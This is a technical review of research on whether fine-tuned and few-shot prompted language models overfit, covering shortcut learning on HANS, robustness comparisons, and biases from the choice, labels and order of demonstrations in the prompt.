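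Over the whole dataset, the cue "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, so a program that used only this cue and guessed when it didn't apply would get 57%. On the test set alone, productivity drops to 0.52 and the program would get only about 51%. BERT must have used many other cues to reach 77%.

The researchers then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the arguments, and it still scored 71%. This shows that cues in the warrants could explain most of BERT's original score, but it doesn't rule out that BERT also used other information. For a stronger test, they added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the correct warrant switched, so that any cue in the warrants pointed equally often to the right and the wrong answer. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to 50%, which is chance. If BERT had learned anything useful about arguments, it should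 have stayed clearly above chance.

This result, from a small training set, is the strongest support for the claim that fine-tuned scores can exaggerate ability. The evidence that the danger grows with a model's expressiveness is weaker. BERT got 71% from the warrants alone, while a much simpler model got at most 61%, so the more expressive model did extract more from the cues. On HANS, though, BERT did noticeably better than the simpler models on two of the three kinds of shortcut, while still scoring far below chance.

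### Large prompted models against small fine-tuned ones

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models. They adapted almost all of them to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, some by fine-tuning and some with SQuAD examples in the prompt. They tested the models on SQuAD and on 15 other question-answering datasets, with text from sources including Reddit, Amazon reviews, news reports and school textbooks. Nearly every model did worse on the other datasets.

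A model with a higher SQuAD score usually does better elsewhere too, so the size of the drop alone is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore fitted a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models, which predicts a model's average score on the other datasets from its SQuAD score. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

effective robustness = score on other data − score the trend line predicts from SQuAD.

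Suppose that fine-tuned models that score 70 on SQuAD typically score 45 on another dataset. A prompted model that scores 70 on SQuAD and 52 on the other dataset would have an effective robustness of 7, the difference between 52 and 45.

Prompted models sat well above the line, both with demonstrations and without. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with demonstrations by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets, so the extra points did not carry over, as Brown and colleagues had warned. The prompted model's advantage was only that its SQuAD score was a better guide to its performance on new data. On SearchQA, which is built from Jeopardy! questions, only the largest prompted models kept this advantage.

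*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reported larger differences. It compared code-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model, given 8 or 16 random demonstrations, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on the full training data. In the table, the score on the familiar kind of data comes before each arrow and the score on shifted data comes after it.

| Shift | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
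|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, new subject areas (MRQA) | 81.6 → 62.1 | 79.8 → 77.2 |
| Language understanding, adversarial rewording (AdvGLUE) | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions, small edits that change the answer | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 |
| Inference, MultiNLI to HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions to PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 |

PAWS consists of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, so models that rely on word overlap do badly on it, as they do on HANS. The prompted model scores 34 points higher on PAWS, a lead that is hard to dismiss. On HANS, GPT-3's score drops less than RoBERTa's (2.3 points against 12.0), but RoBERTa still scores higher. GPT-3's drop is small partly because it did worse on MultiNLI. A small drop means that the benchmark score is a good guide to performance elsewhere,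 but that performance may still be poor.

On the reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 77.2 on the new subject areas whether its demonstrations came from those areas or from the old ones. Si and colleagues suggested that demonstrations mainly show the model what the task is and convey little about the data. If so, a model is less likely to learn a narrow distribution from a prompt than from fine-tuning, as Brown and colleagues argued.

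However, these results cannot show that prompting produced the gap, because the models differed in other ways that could have produced it. As in the SuperGLUE comparison, GPT-3 was hundreds of times larger than the fine-tuned model. It was also pre-trained on different text, and it was given at most 16 labelled examples, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the whole training set.

### Separating weight updates from narrow data

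The 2020 argument does not separate two differences between few-shot prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it also uses much more narrow, task-specific data. When prompted models generalise better, either difference could be the reason. Researchers can separate the two by fine-tuning on a handful of examples, or by putting thousands of examples in a prompt.

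Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on OPT, a family of base models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pre-trained on the same text. They gave each model 16 examples, either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data, and repeated the test with 10 different draws of examples. The examples came from MultiNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset. To test the models on data from a different distribution, they used the word-overlap part of HANS. They also ran a version with Quora questions and PAWS.

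In models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights, prompting and fine-tuning had average HANS scores within about three points of each other. With 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points after RTE and 9 points after MultiNLI. With 13 billion, the leads were 11 and 8 points. With 30 billion, prompting was 2 points ahead after RTE and level after MultiNLI. With the same data and models, fine-tuning did not harm generalisation, and at two sizes it helped. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar advantage for fine-tuning at most sizes of Pythia, another family of base models.

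Both methods gave erratic results. The prompted 30-billion-weight model generalised well from MultiNLI to HANS in only 4 of 10 draws, and on the Quora task only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat a program that always gives the most common answer. Results also varied with the checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The figures above come from checkpoints that did best on familiar data. When the researchers picked the checkpoints that did best on HANS, smaller fine-tuned models also generalised well, but this choice uses the same test that the comparison is about. They found that 50 items from the shifted data were enough to identify a good checkpoint. However, a tester with 50 such items could also put some of them in a prompt, so the comparison would no longer be even.

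Other work had already shown that fine-tuning on a few examples can work well. Mosbach and colleagues recount that in 2022 researchers fine-tuned T0, a model already trained on many tasks, by adjusting only a small number of weights. This method, T-Few, was more accurate than GPT-3 prompted with demonstrations. The comparison used different models and did not test them on shifted data, so it is evidence about accuracy but not about overfitting.

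### How much the amount of data matters

If fine-tuning on narrow data harms generalisation, a model should generalise worse as it is trained on more of that data. Awadalla and colleagues found that two GPT-style models with more than a billion weights lost effective robustness as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, even though their SQuAD scores rose. By contrast, the larger models tested by Mosbach and colleagues scored higher on HANS as the number of examples rose to 128. The two results are compatible because Awadalla and colleagues measured performance against a trend line, so a model can lose effective robustness while its score on new data stays level or rises. They also fine-tuned no GPT-style model with more than about 1.5 billion weights, and in the study by Mosbach and colleagues, the small models did not benefit from more data.

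*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found, across 14 datasets, that models needing fewer training examples often did not generalise better. The reason to expect that they would is that a model that never sees the word "cat" in training cannot learn that "cat" predicts a contradiction. Fine-tuning BERT with a natural-language prompt instead of a new output layer did improve average robustness when examples were few, but the benefit had disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for judging whether a review is positive. Zero-shot models, which had no task data, were on average no more robust than models fine-tuned with prompts. These results weaken the general principle that needing less data makes a model more robust, but the study did not test few-shot prompting, where demonstrations are placed in the prompt.

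They also varied the size of BERT. Larger versions needed fewer examples on every task but were more robust on average only for reviews. Awadalla and colleagues likewise found little relation between size and robustness among their fine-tuned models. Together with the gains that Mosbach and colleagues saw in larger models, this counts against the claim that the danger necessarily grows as models become more expressive. More expressive models may be able to extract more from a dataset's quirks, but bigger pre-trained models also have better alternatives to use.

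### Many-shot prompting

GPT-3's context window was so short that prompts could usually hold only a few examples, but later models have room for many more. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for models with around 7 billion weights, given up to about 2,000 demonstrations in the prompt. The tasks included sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories and sorting requests to an assistant into 151. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 points over five datasets.

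Bertsch and colleagues found that prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, when both used the same, fairly small number of examples. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit into the prompt gave the best result on most datasets. On the task with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples. They tested only on data from the same source as the demonstrations, so their results show that many-shot prompting can compete with fine-tuning on accuracy, but not whether a prompt with 2,000 narrow examples carries the same risks as fine-tuning on them.

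In their study of how the long prompts work, accuracy hardly changed when they stopped most demonstrations from influencing how the model processed the others and let only the test item draw on all of them. They took this to mean that the model mostly looks up relevant examples instead of building a general rule from the whole set. Such a lookup should work best when the test items resemble the demonstrations, which gives some reason for concern about how well the model generalises to items that don't.

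More demonstrations do not always help, even on familiar data. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three demonstrations matched fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 900 demonstrations, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Bertsch and colleagues saw no such drop, perhaps partly because they had excluded tasks where performance fell between one and ten demonstrations or was near zero throughout. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) also cites recent findings that extra demonstrations can hurt, especially in smaller models.

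### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model new facts instead of examples of a task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they either put an entire training set in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, or fine-tuned the model on it. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. One dataset described invented celebrities. For some of them, the training documents always gave the name before the description, as in a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options.

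The model was almost always right when the sentences were in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing. It kept choosing names that had followed a description during training, whatever the question was. This is close to the overfitting that Brown and colleagues had in mind, because the fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to end a sentence, which is a fact about the training data and not about the celebrities.

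Prompting had a smaller advantage on other tests. The advantage was clear for syllogisms and weaker for reversed comparisons between invented things. In a larger dataset about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, it nearly disappeared for categories the model had been given only one fact about. The more varied data also made fine-tuning less brittle, and fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals in this hierarchy, perhaps because other sentences gave the same information indirectly.

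The researchers then asked a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched prompting on the celebrity test and beat it on many of the others. As with the extra HANS pairs, changing the data fixed the failure, even though the method still changed the weights. The experiment does not settle which method is fairer for testing, because the prompted model could consult the facts while it answered, whereas the fine-tuned model had to recall them.

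### A controlled test with invented languages

Results on natural language are hard to compare because pre-training text may contain the test data, and because nobody can measure exactly how different two datasets are. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using artificial languages. A short grammar generates strings of symbols, such as digits, and the model must learn the pattern from sample strings, without any instruction. The researchers tested 18 base models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights and used the same sample strings for prompting and fine-tuning.

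Comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one required a score that means the same thing for both. Each valid string was paired with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, and the test was whether the model gave the valid string a higher probability. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string outranks a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

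Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough samples, typically around 500. Prompting with up to 32 samples gave much more varied results, from 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral down to 0.59 for Llama-3, and the order of the model families did not simply follow size or release date. For most models, fine-tuning was clearly better on new strings from the same language. The researchers then changed one to five rules of the grammar to make related languages. The two methods did about equally well on these, and both generalised only to the nearest language.

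Awadalla and colleagues had found the same pattern among their best models. Fine-tuning scores higher on familiar data but loses its lead when the data changes. This fits the claim that fine-tuned scores exaggerate ability, but not the further idea that prompted models are better at the underlying task. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MultiNLI, fine-tuning also did better on shifted data, as it had for Mosbach and colleagues.

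They also attribute part of the disagreement between earlier studies to training length. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for 2 to 5 passes over the data, while Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 and kept the best model. Mosbach and colleagues, who used 40, cite work in which BERT-type models learned to do well on HANS after long enough fine-tuning. Some of the brittleness in older results may therefore come from stopping training too early.

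### The four combinations

The table sorts the main results by the two variables that the 2020 argument joins together.

| | A few examples | Hundreds or thousands |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights frozen** | Few-shot prompting. Si and colleagues saw GPT-3 drop 2 points from MultiNLI to HANS, with 16 demonstrations. OPT models did worse on HANS than their fine-tuned twins at 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and about as well at 30 billion. | Many-shot prompting. Bertsch and colleagues saw an average gain of 36.8 points from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations, on familiar data only. Lampinen and colleagues saw almost perfect reversals with a full set of facts in the prompt. |
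| **Weights updated** | Few-shot fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues saw it beat prompting on HANS by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion weights, with 16 examples. T-Few beat GPT-3 on familiar data. | Full fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues saw BERT score 84% on MultiNLI and 0% on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped. Ghosh and colleagues saw it lead on familiar strings and tie on shifted ones. |

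The results for full fine-tuning support Brown and colleagues, because training on large amounts of narrow data can produce scores that fall sharply on slightly different items. The results for few-shot fine-tuning do not, because changing the weights on 16 examples did no worse than prompting with the same 16. The small number of examples and the breadth of pre-training seem to protect few-shot tests from this problem more than the frozen weights do. Many-shot prompting is the least certain case, since researchers have mostly tested it on familiar data.

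Some methods fit more than one category in the table. Test-time training fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the demonstrations in the prompt, uses that copy to answer the question, and then discards it. Like few-shot prompting, it uses only the data in the prompt and starts each test item with the original model, but it changes the weights to produce an answer. A tester who objects to fine-tuning because the data is narrow would have no more reason to object to test-time training on five examples than to a prompt containing the same five.

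In-context fine-tuning updates a model's weights on training items preceded by demonstrations, so that the model gets better at using demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open models on translation, turning questions into database queries, and a related parsing task. Models trained with randomly picked demonstrations gained little from relevant demonstrations at test time. Models trained with demonstrations similar to each item did worse on items without close matches and tended to copy answers from the prompt. In both cases the models had overfitted to the way their training prompts were put together, even though the training was meant to make them adaptable. Training with a mix of similar and dissimilar demonstrations fixed both problems.

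### How far the older results carry over

The worst failures came from small models. The BERT that scored 0% on parts of HANS was the smaller of the two standard versions. By 2022, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large and a prompted GPT-3 both scored above 75% on HANS as a whole, although half of its items can be answered correctly with the shortcut alone. Current leading models are unlikely to fail the way BERT did. But the datasets have not changed, so a high score on SNLI or MultiNLI still partly measures how well a system detects the habits of crowdworkers.

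The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is hard to extend to larger or instruction-tuned models. In the OPT experiments, prompted models' scores on HANS rose by about 7 points between 13 and 30 billion weights when the examples came from RTE, while fine-tuned models' scores fell by about 5. If that trend continued, prompting would overtake fine-tuning in larger models, but the trend is based on one step in size and ten draws of examples. Ghosh and colleagues stopped at 13 billion weights and left out instruction-tuned models. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one instruction-tuned model. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up to 3,000 demonstrations of the 151-category task, accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed.

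GPT-3's weights in 2020 came straight from pre-training, but companies now usually train models further before release, on instructions and on many kinds of problem, some of which may resemble the benchmark. Freezing a model's weights during a test prevents it from overfitting to the demonstrations through weight updates, but does not rule out overfitting from earlier training.

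## How the choice, labels and order of examples mislead a model

A short prompt usually doesn't contain rare shortcuts such as word overlap, but its examples can have chance patterns that mislead a model even when its weights are frozen. For example, three of the four film reviews in a prompt may be positive, or the last two may be negative, and neither pattern helps predict whether the next review is positive. If such patterns determine a model's answers, the model has overfitted to its demonstrations, even though the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

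### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They picked ten sets of four demonstrations and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two demonstrations, the model got 88.5% right when the negative demonstration came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

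They traced this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. It can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, which sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, the same model scored 36.0% with no demonstration and 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the topic of that single example. One example is very weak evidence of how common a topic is. A learner that started by treating all 14 topics as equally likely and counted the example as one more observation would raise that topic's share only from 7% to 13%. Not every model gets worse with one demonstration, and the largest GPT-3 improved from 22.0% to 79.3% on DBPedia.

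Recency bias is a model's tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most common label. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of a test set that was half positive. Recency bias also affects tasks without fixed labels, such as LAMA, which asks for facts like a person's birthplace. Half of the model's answers on LAMA repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only a quarter of the correct answers were among those four. The model overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

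Common-token bias comes from pre-training, not from the demonstrations. GPT-3 predicted the DBPedia label "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset has equal numbers of each. The model tended to predict a label more often when its name was more common on the web (r = 0.67). *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) adds another source of bias, the associations a model forms in pre-training between a task's typical vocabulary and certain label names.

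*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes a mechanism for the majority bias. A Transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier positions in the text, and the attention weights at any position sum to one. If the final position attends to every label in the prompt, a label that appears more often receives more attention in total. When the researchers removed one demonstration from the prompt, the total attention on its label fell in both models they tested.

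Shortcuts such as the word "not" appear in the test set as well as the training data, so they raise a fine-tuned model's score. Accidental patterns in four demonstrations rarely appear in a test set with balanced labels, so they lower the model's score. They can raise it if the test set's labels are skewed in the same way as the prompt's. Overfitting to demonstrations therefore mostly makes a few-shot score too low, which is a different unfairness from the one Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid.

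### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases often amount to a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability of more than 50% for "Positive". The model could still tell positive and negative reviews apart, and raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have given it an accuracy of 94%.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any extra labelled data. The tester keeps the demonstrations and replaces the test item with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. With one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The corrected scores are

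q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)^−1 and b = 0.

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the labels of a test item, rescaled to sum to one, and p_cf lists the corresponding probabilities for the content-free input. Multiplying by W divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax turns these ratios back into probabilities without changing their order, so the answer is the label with the largest ratio.

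Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative" with this prompt. Calibration divides these by 0.618 and 0.382, which gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the calibrated answer is "Negative". Holtzman and colleagues tested a similar method that divides by unconditional probability, but contextual calibration keeps the demonstrations in the prompt when it measures the bias, so it can also correct for biases that they introduce.

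The table gives some of the mean accuracies that Zhao and colleagues measured over five random sets of demonstrations, in per cent.

| Dataset | GPT-3 size (weights) | Demonstrations | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
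| TREC (6 question types) | 175 billion | 8 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

In most cases, calibration also made scores vary less between sets of demonstrations. It helped little where the largest model already did well, and it did not help on RTE with eight demonstrations.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, later tested contextual calibration on ten models with 7 to 40 billion weights, using 279 classification tasks. It brought little or no gain, and it made the label bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. The researchers suspected that the strings it uses as input, such as "N/A", are too unlike the inputs used to train those models. Their own method removes one demonstration from the prompt, uses it as the test input, repeats this for every demonstration and averages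 the results, weighting each label equally. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this beat the other calibration methods on both accuracy and bias.

### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, kept the labels balanced to study order alone. They tested all 24 orders of two positive and two negative SST-2 examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. In most of the bad cases, the model gave nearly all test items the same label. Contextual calibration raised accuracy, but it still varied widely with the order.

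No order was good for every model. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between scores on GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and at 175 billion weights was 0.05, so an order's score on one model was almost useless for predicting its score on the other. The same was true of the six possible label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives. Recency bias, a tendency to favour the label of the last example, cannot be the whole explanation, because the patterns should then have ranked alike across models.

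On some tasks, a larger model's accuracy varied less with the choice and order of examples. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Because of the cost, these figures come from just two sets of examples, each tested in 12 orders.

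Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order without labelled data. For each candidate order, the model generates new inputs in the style of the demonstrations. The tester pools these inputs, discards any labels the model attached to them, and has the model classify them under each order. The score of an order is the entropy of the predicted labels,

−Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. For two labels, an even split scores 0.69 and a 95-to-5 split scores 0.20. Keeping the four highest-scoring orders improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over 11 datasets. The method favours orders that spread predictions evenly, so it suits tasks whose labels are about equally common.

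Newer models are less sensitive to the choice and order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5-nano was one of the more sensitive models, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders. *OptiSeq* (2025) reported larger swings with three examples, about 17 points on text classification, and found that the best order differed from one test item to the next.

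### Constant answers that look like guesses

A model that gives every item the same label scores about 50% on a balanced two-label task, as does one that guesses. GPT-3's 49.4% on WiC, the word-sense task, could have come from either. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights for constant answers. Two were ordinary language models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The tests gave each model equal numbers of examples of both labels and used 20 pairs of label words.

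For some label pairs, all five models gave most items the same label. With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave one label to at least 80% of items for 13 of the 18 pairs on which its output could be read, and Qwen3.5-9B did so for 7 of 20. Even with the natural labels "positive" and "negative", four of the five models answered "positive" to 88% or more of the items. The order of the examples could also reverse the answers. With film reviews labelled "ancient" and "modern" instead, three models answered almost only "ancient" when the labels alternated, but all five answered mostly "modern" when the examples were grouped by label.

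To detect collapse, Guo and Yuan computed the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities for each test item. A model has collapsed if this ratio strongly favours one label on almost every item, whatever its accuracy. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 collapsed cases. Subtracting the average log-ratio over all test items rebalanced the predictions in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In those 36 cases the model still distinguished the items, so a score near chance would have badly understated its ability. This subtraction needs the whole test set at once and assumes balanced labels, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for everyday use.

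### Patterns that fit the examples but not the task

Demonstrations can mislead even when their labels are correct and balanced, because more than one rule may fit them. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, including Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging bets.

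Each question in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average gain weighted by probability. In one demonstration, a player has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, so the expected value is 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55. The player loses, and the answer is "N". In all ten demonstrations, bets with a positive expected value win and bets with a negative one lose, so the simpler rule "Y if the player won" also gives the correct answers.

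The two rules give different answers on the test item. A player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet's expected value is −$46.70, so the right answer is "N", but the simpler rule gives "Y" because the player won. Small models did about as well as guessing. Many models trained with more than roughly 10^22 arithmetic operations did worse than guessing, because they could pick up the misleading pattern but did not apply the intended rule.

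This is the danger that Brown and colleagues described for fine-tuning, but it did not keep growing as models got larger. Google's PaLM models got worse and then better at the task as their size increased, and GPT-4 did well on it. The strong decline appeared in older models from DeepMind and Anthropic.

In another winner, Repetitive Algebra, nine demonstrations had the answer 39, the tenth had 35, and the correct answer to the test item was 39. A model that copied the most common answer would therefore be right by luck, while one that copied the last answer would be wrong. Several model families got worse with size because the larger models favoured the last answer more strongly. GPT-4 was almost always right.

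Whether a model avoids relying on spurious patterns in its examples depends partly on its earlier training. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a small Transformer from scratch to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds from labelled examples. Most of the birds appeared against a matching background of land or water, and a network trained in the usual way relied on that background. The researchers then built training sequences in which the background predicted the label among the examples but not for the test item. The network trained on these sequences matched and sometimes beat standard methods designed for this problem, but it did not generalise well to other tasks with spurious features. Few language models have been deliberately trained this way, so any resistance they have to such patterns must come from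 what they happened to learn in pre-training.

### Eight answers of "cat"

The most extreme accident is a prompt whose demonstrations all have the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt had eight demonstrations that paired a description with an animal, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Liu scored the models on descriptions of dogs, counting an answer as right if "dog" got a higher probability than "cat".

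Accuracy was between 0% and 12% when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and between 51% and 86% when the labels were balanced. The balanced scores are a weak baseline, since four of the six models scored 60% or below on a choice between two words. With no demonstrations, the three model families scored 90% to 100%. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels.

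The effect also appeared on sentiment, temperature and size, where the gap between balanced and uniform labels was at least 84 points in each of three models. On a version with four animals, scores fell from between 78% and 92% to 0%. For Pythia-1B, one of the smaller models, contextual calibration raised the score on the animal task from 0% to only 60%.

It is less clear that the models were wrong. After eight answers of "cat", an ideal learner has at least two rules to consider. R is "name the animal", and C is "always answer cat". By Bayes' theorem,

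P(C | examples) / P(R | examples) = P(C)/P(R) × P(labels | descriptions, C) / P(labels | descriptions, R).

If all eight descriptions are of cats, both rules predict every label perfectly. The last ratio is 1, so the examples leave the learner's initial opinion of the two rules unchanged. If four of the descriptions are of dogs, four labels are wrong under rule R. With a labelling error rate of 5%, the probability of that is about 5 in a million, so the examples favour rule C by nearly 200,000 to 1, and "cat" is the sensible answer to a description of a barking animal. The paper does not clearly state which animals the uniform prompts described, and the verdict on the models depends on this.

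Even when all the descriptions fit cats, a model may have good reason to repeat the label "cat". A base model continues documents, and many documents contain lists in which every entry ends the same way, such as a register of cats at a shelter. The prompt contained no instruction and never showed "dog" as a possible answer. Liu acknowledges that, under the Bayesian account of in-context learning, uniform labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant output.

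The effect of position is the best evidence of failure. Liu replaced one of the eight demonstrations with a correctly labelled "dog" example. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when the example came last and changed nothing when it came first. A single "dog" label rules out "always answer cat" in any position, so a learner that treats the examples as separate instances of one task should give the same answer both times. The order effects that Lu and colleagues found are evidence against the models for the same reason. Models may rely more on later examples because the latest lines in ordinary documents are often the best guide to the next one. That would explain the behaviour, but it would not make the score a better measure of whether the model can tell cats from dogs.

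Liu's two other arguments for failure are weaker. One experiment used five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which Liu considers inconsistent with Bayesian inference because the labels carry no information. But a person who saw only invented words in the answer slot might reasonably conclude that "dog" was not an allowed answer. The other argument uses predictions read from the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B. "Dog" was ahead almost every time around layer 10 of 16, but never by layer 14. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would not compute the right answer and then discard it. Yet a network could identify the animal in its middle layers and apply the rule it had inferred from the prompt in later ones.

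### Instructions and larger models

An instruction can remove much of this ambiguity, because a prompt that asks whether a description fits a dog or a cat makes the constant rule an unlikely reading. Reif and Schwartz used prompts with instructions on 197 two-label tasks and varied the share of the more common label among eight demonstrations from 50% to 100%. Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 and 13 billion weights changed little until more than 75% of the demonstrations had the same label, and instruction-tuned versions were less sensitive than base models. The effect was much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues saw in the smallest GPT-3, although the models, tasks and prompts all differed.

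Instruction tuning alone did not prevent fixation. With plain-text prompts, Liu found gaps of 52 to 87 points in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Putting the same prompt into the chat format used in training cut the Llama model's gap to 18 points. In that format, the Qwen model did better with uniform labels than with balanced ones, which Liu attributes to an unpredictable interaction between the format and the labels.

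Liu tested no model with more than 8 billion weights, so it is unknown whether fixation this strong occurs in much larger ones. Milder majority-label bias does appear in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of its time. *BiasICL* (2025) gave it and other vision-language models demonstrations that paired medical images with diagnoses. The models' rate of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a higher share of positive examples suggests that the condition is more common, which should matter when an image is unclear. But the researchers had set the share themselves, so it was no evidence of whether the next patient had the condition.

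## Prompts tuned on held-out data and test items seen in training

A few-shot score can also depend on data outside the prompt. Brown and colleagues argued that a model has less opportunity to learn a narrow distribution when its weights are frozen and it sees few examples. But a tester may have used hundreds of other labelled examples to design the prompt, and the pre-training text may have contained the test items. Both can raise the score, and neither is included in K, the number of examples in the prompt.

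### Three settings under one name

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, separated three settings that researchers had all called few-shot learning:

- In tuned few-shot learning, the researcher has a few training examples and a large held-out set, and uses the held-out set to pick the prompt and other settings.
- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher picks the settings on other tasks and then applies them to a new one.
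- In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples of the task itself and must make every choice with them.

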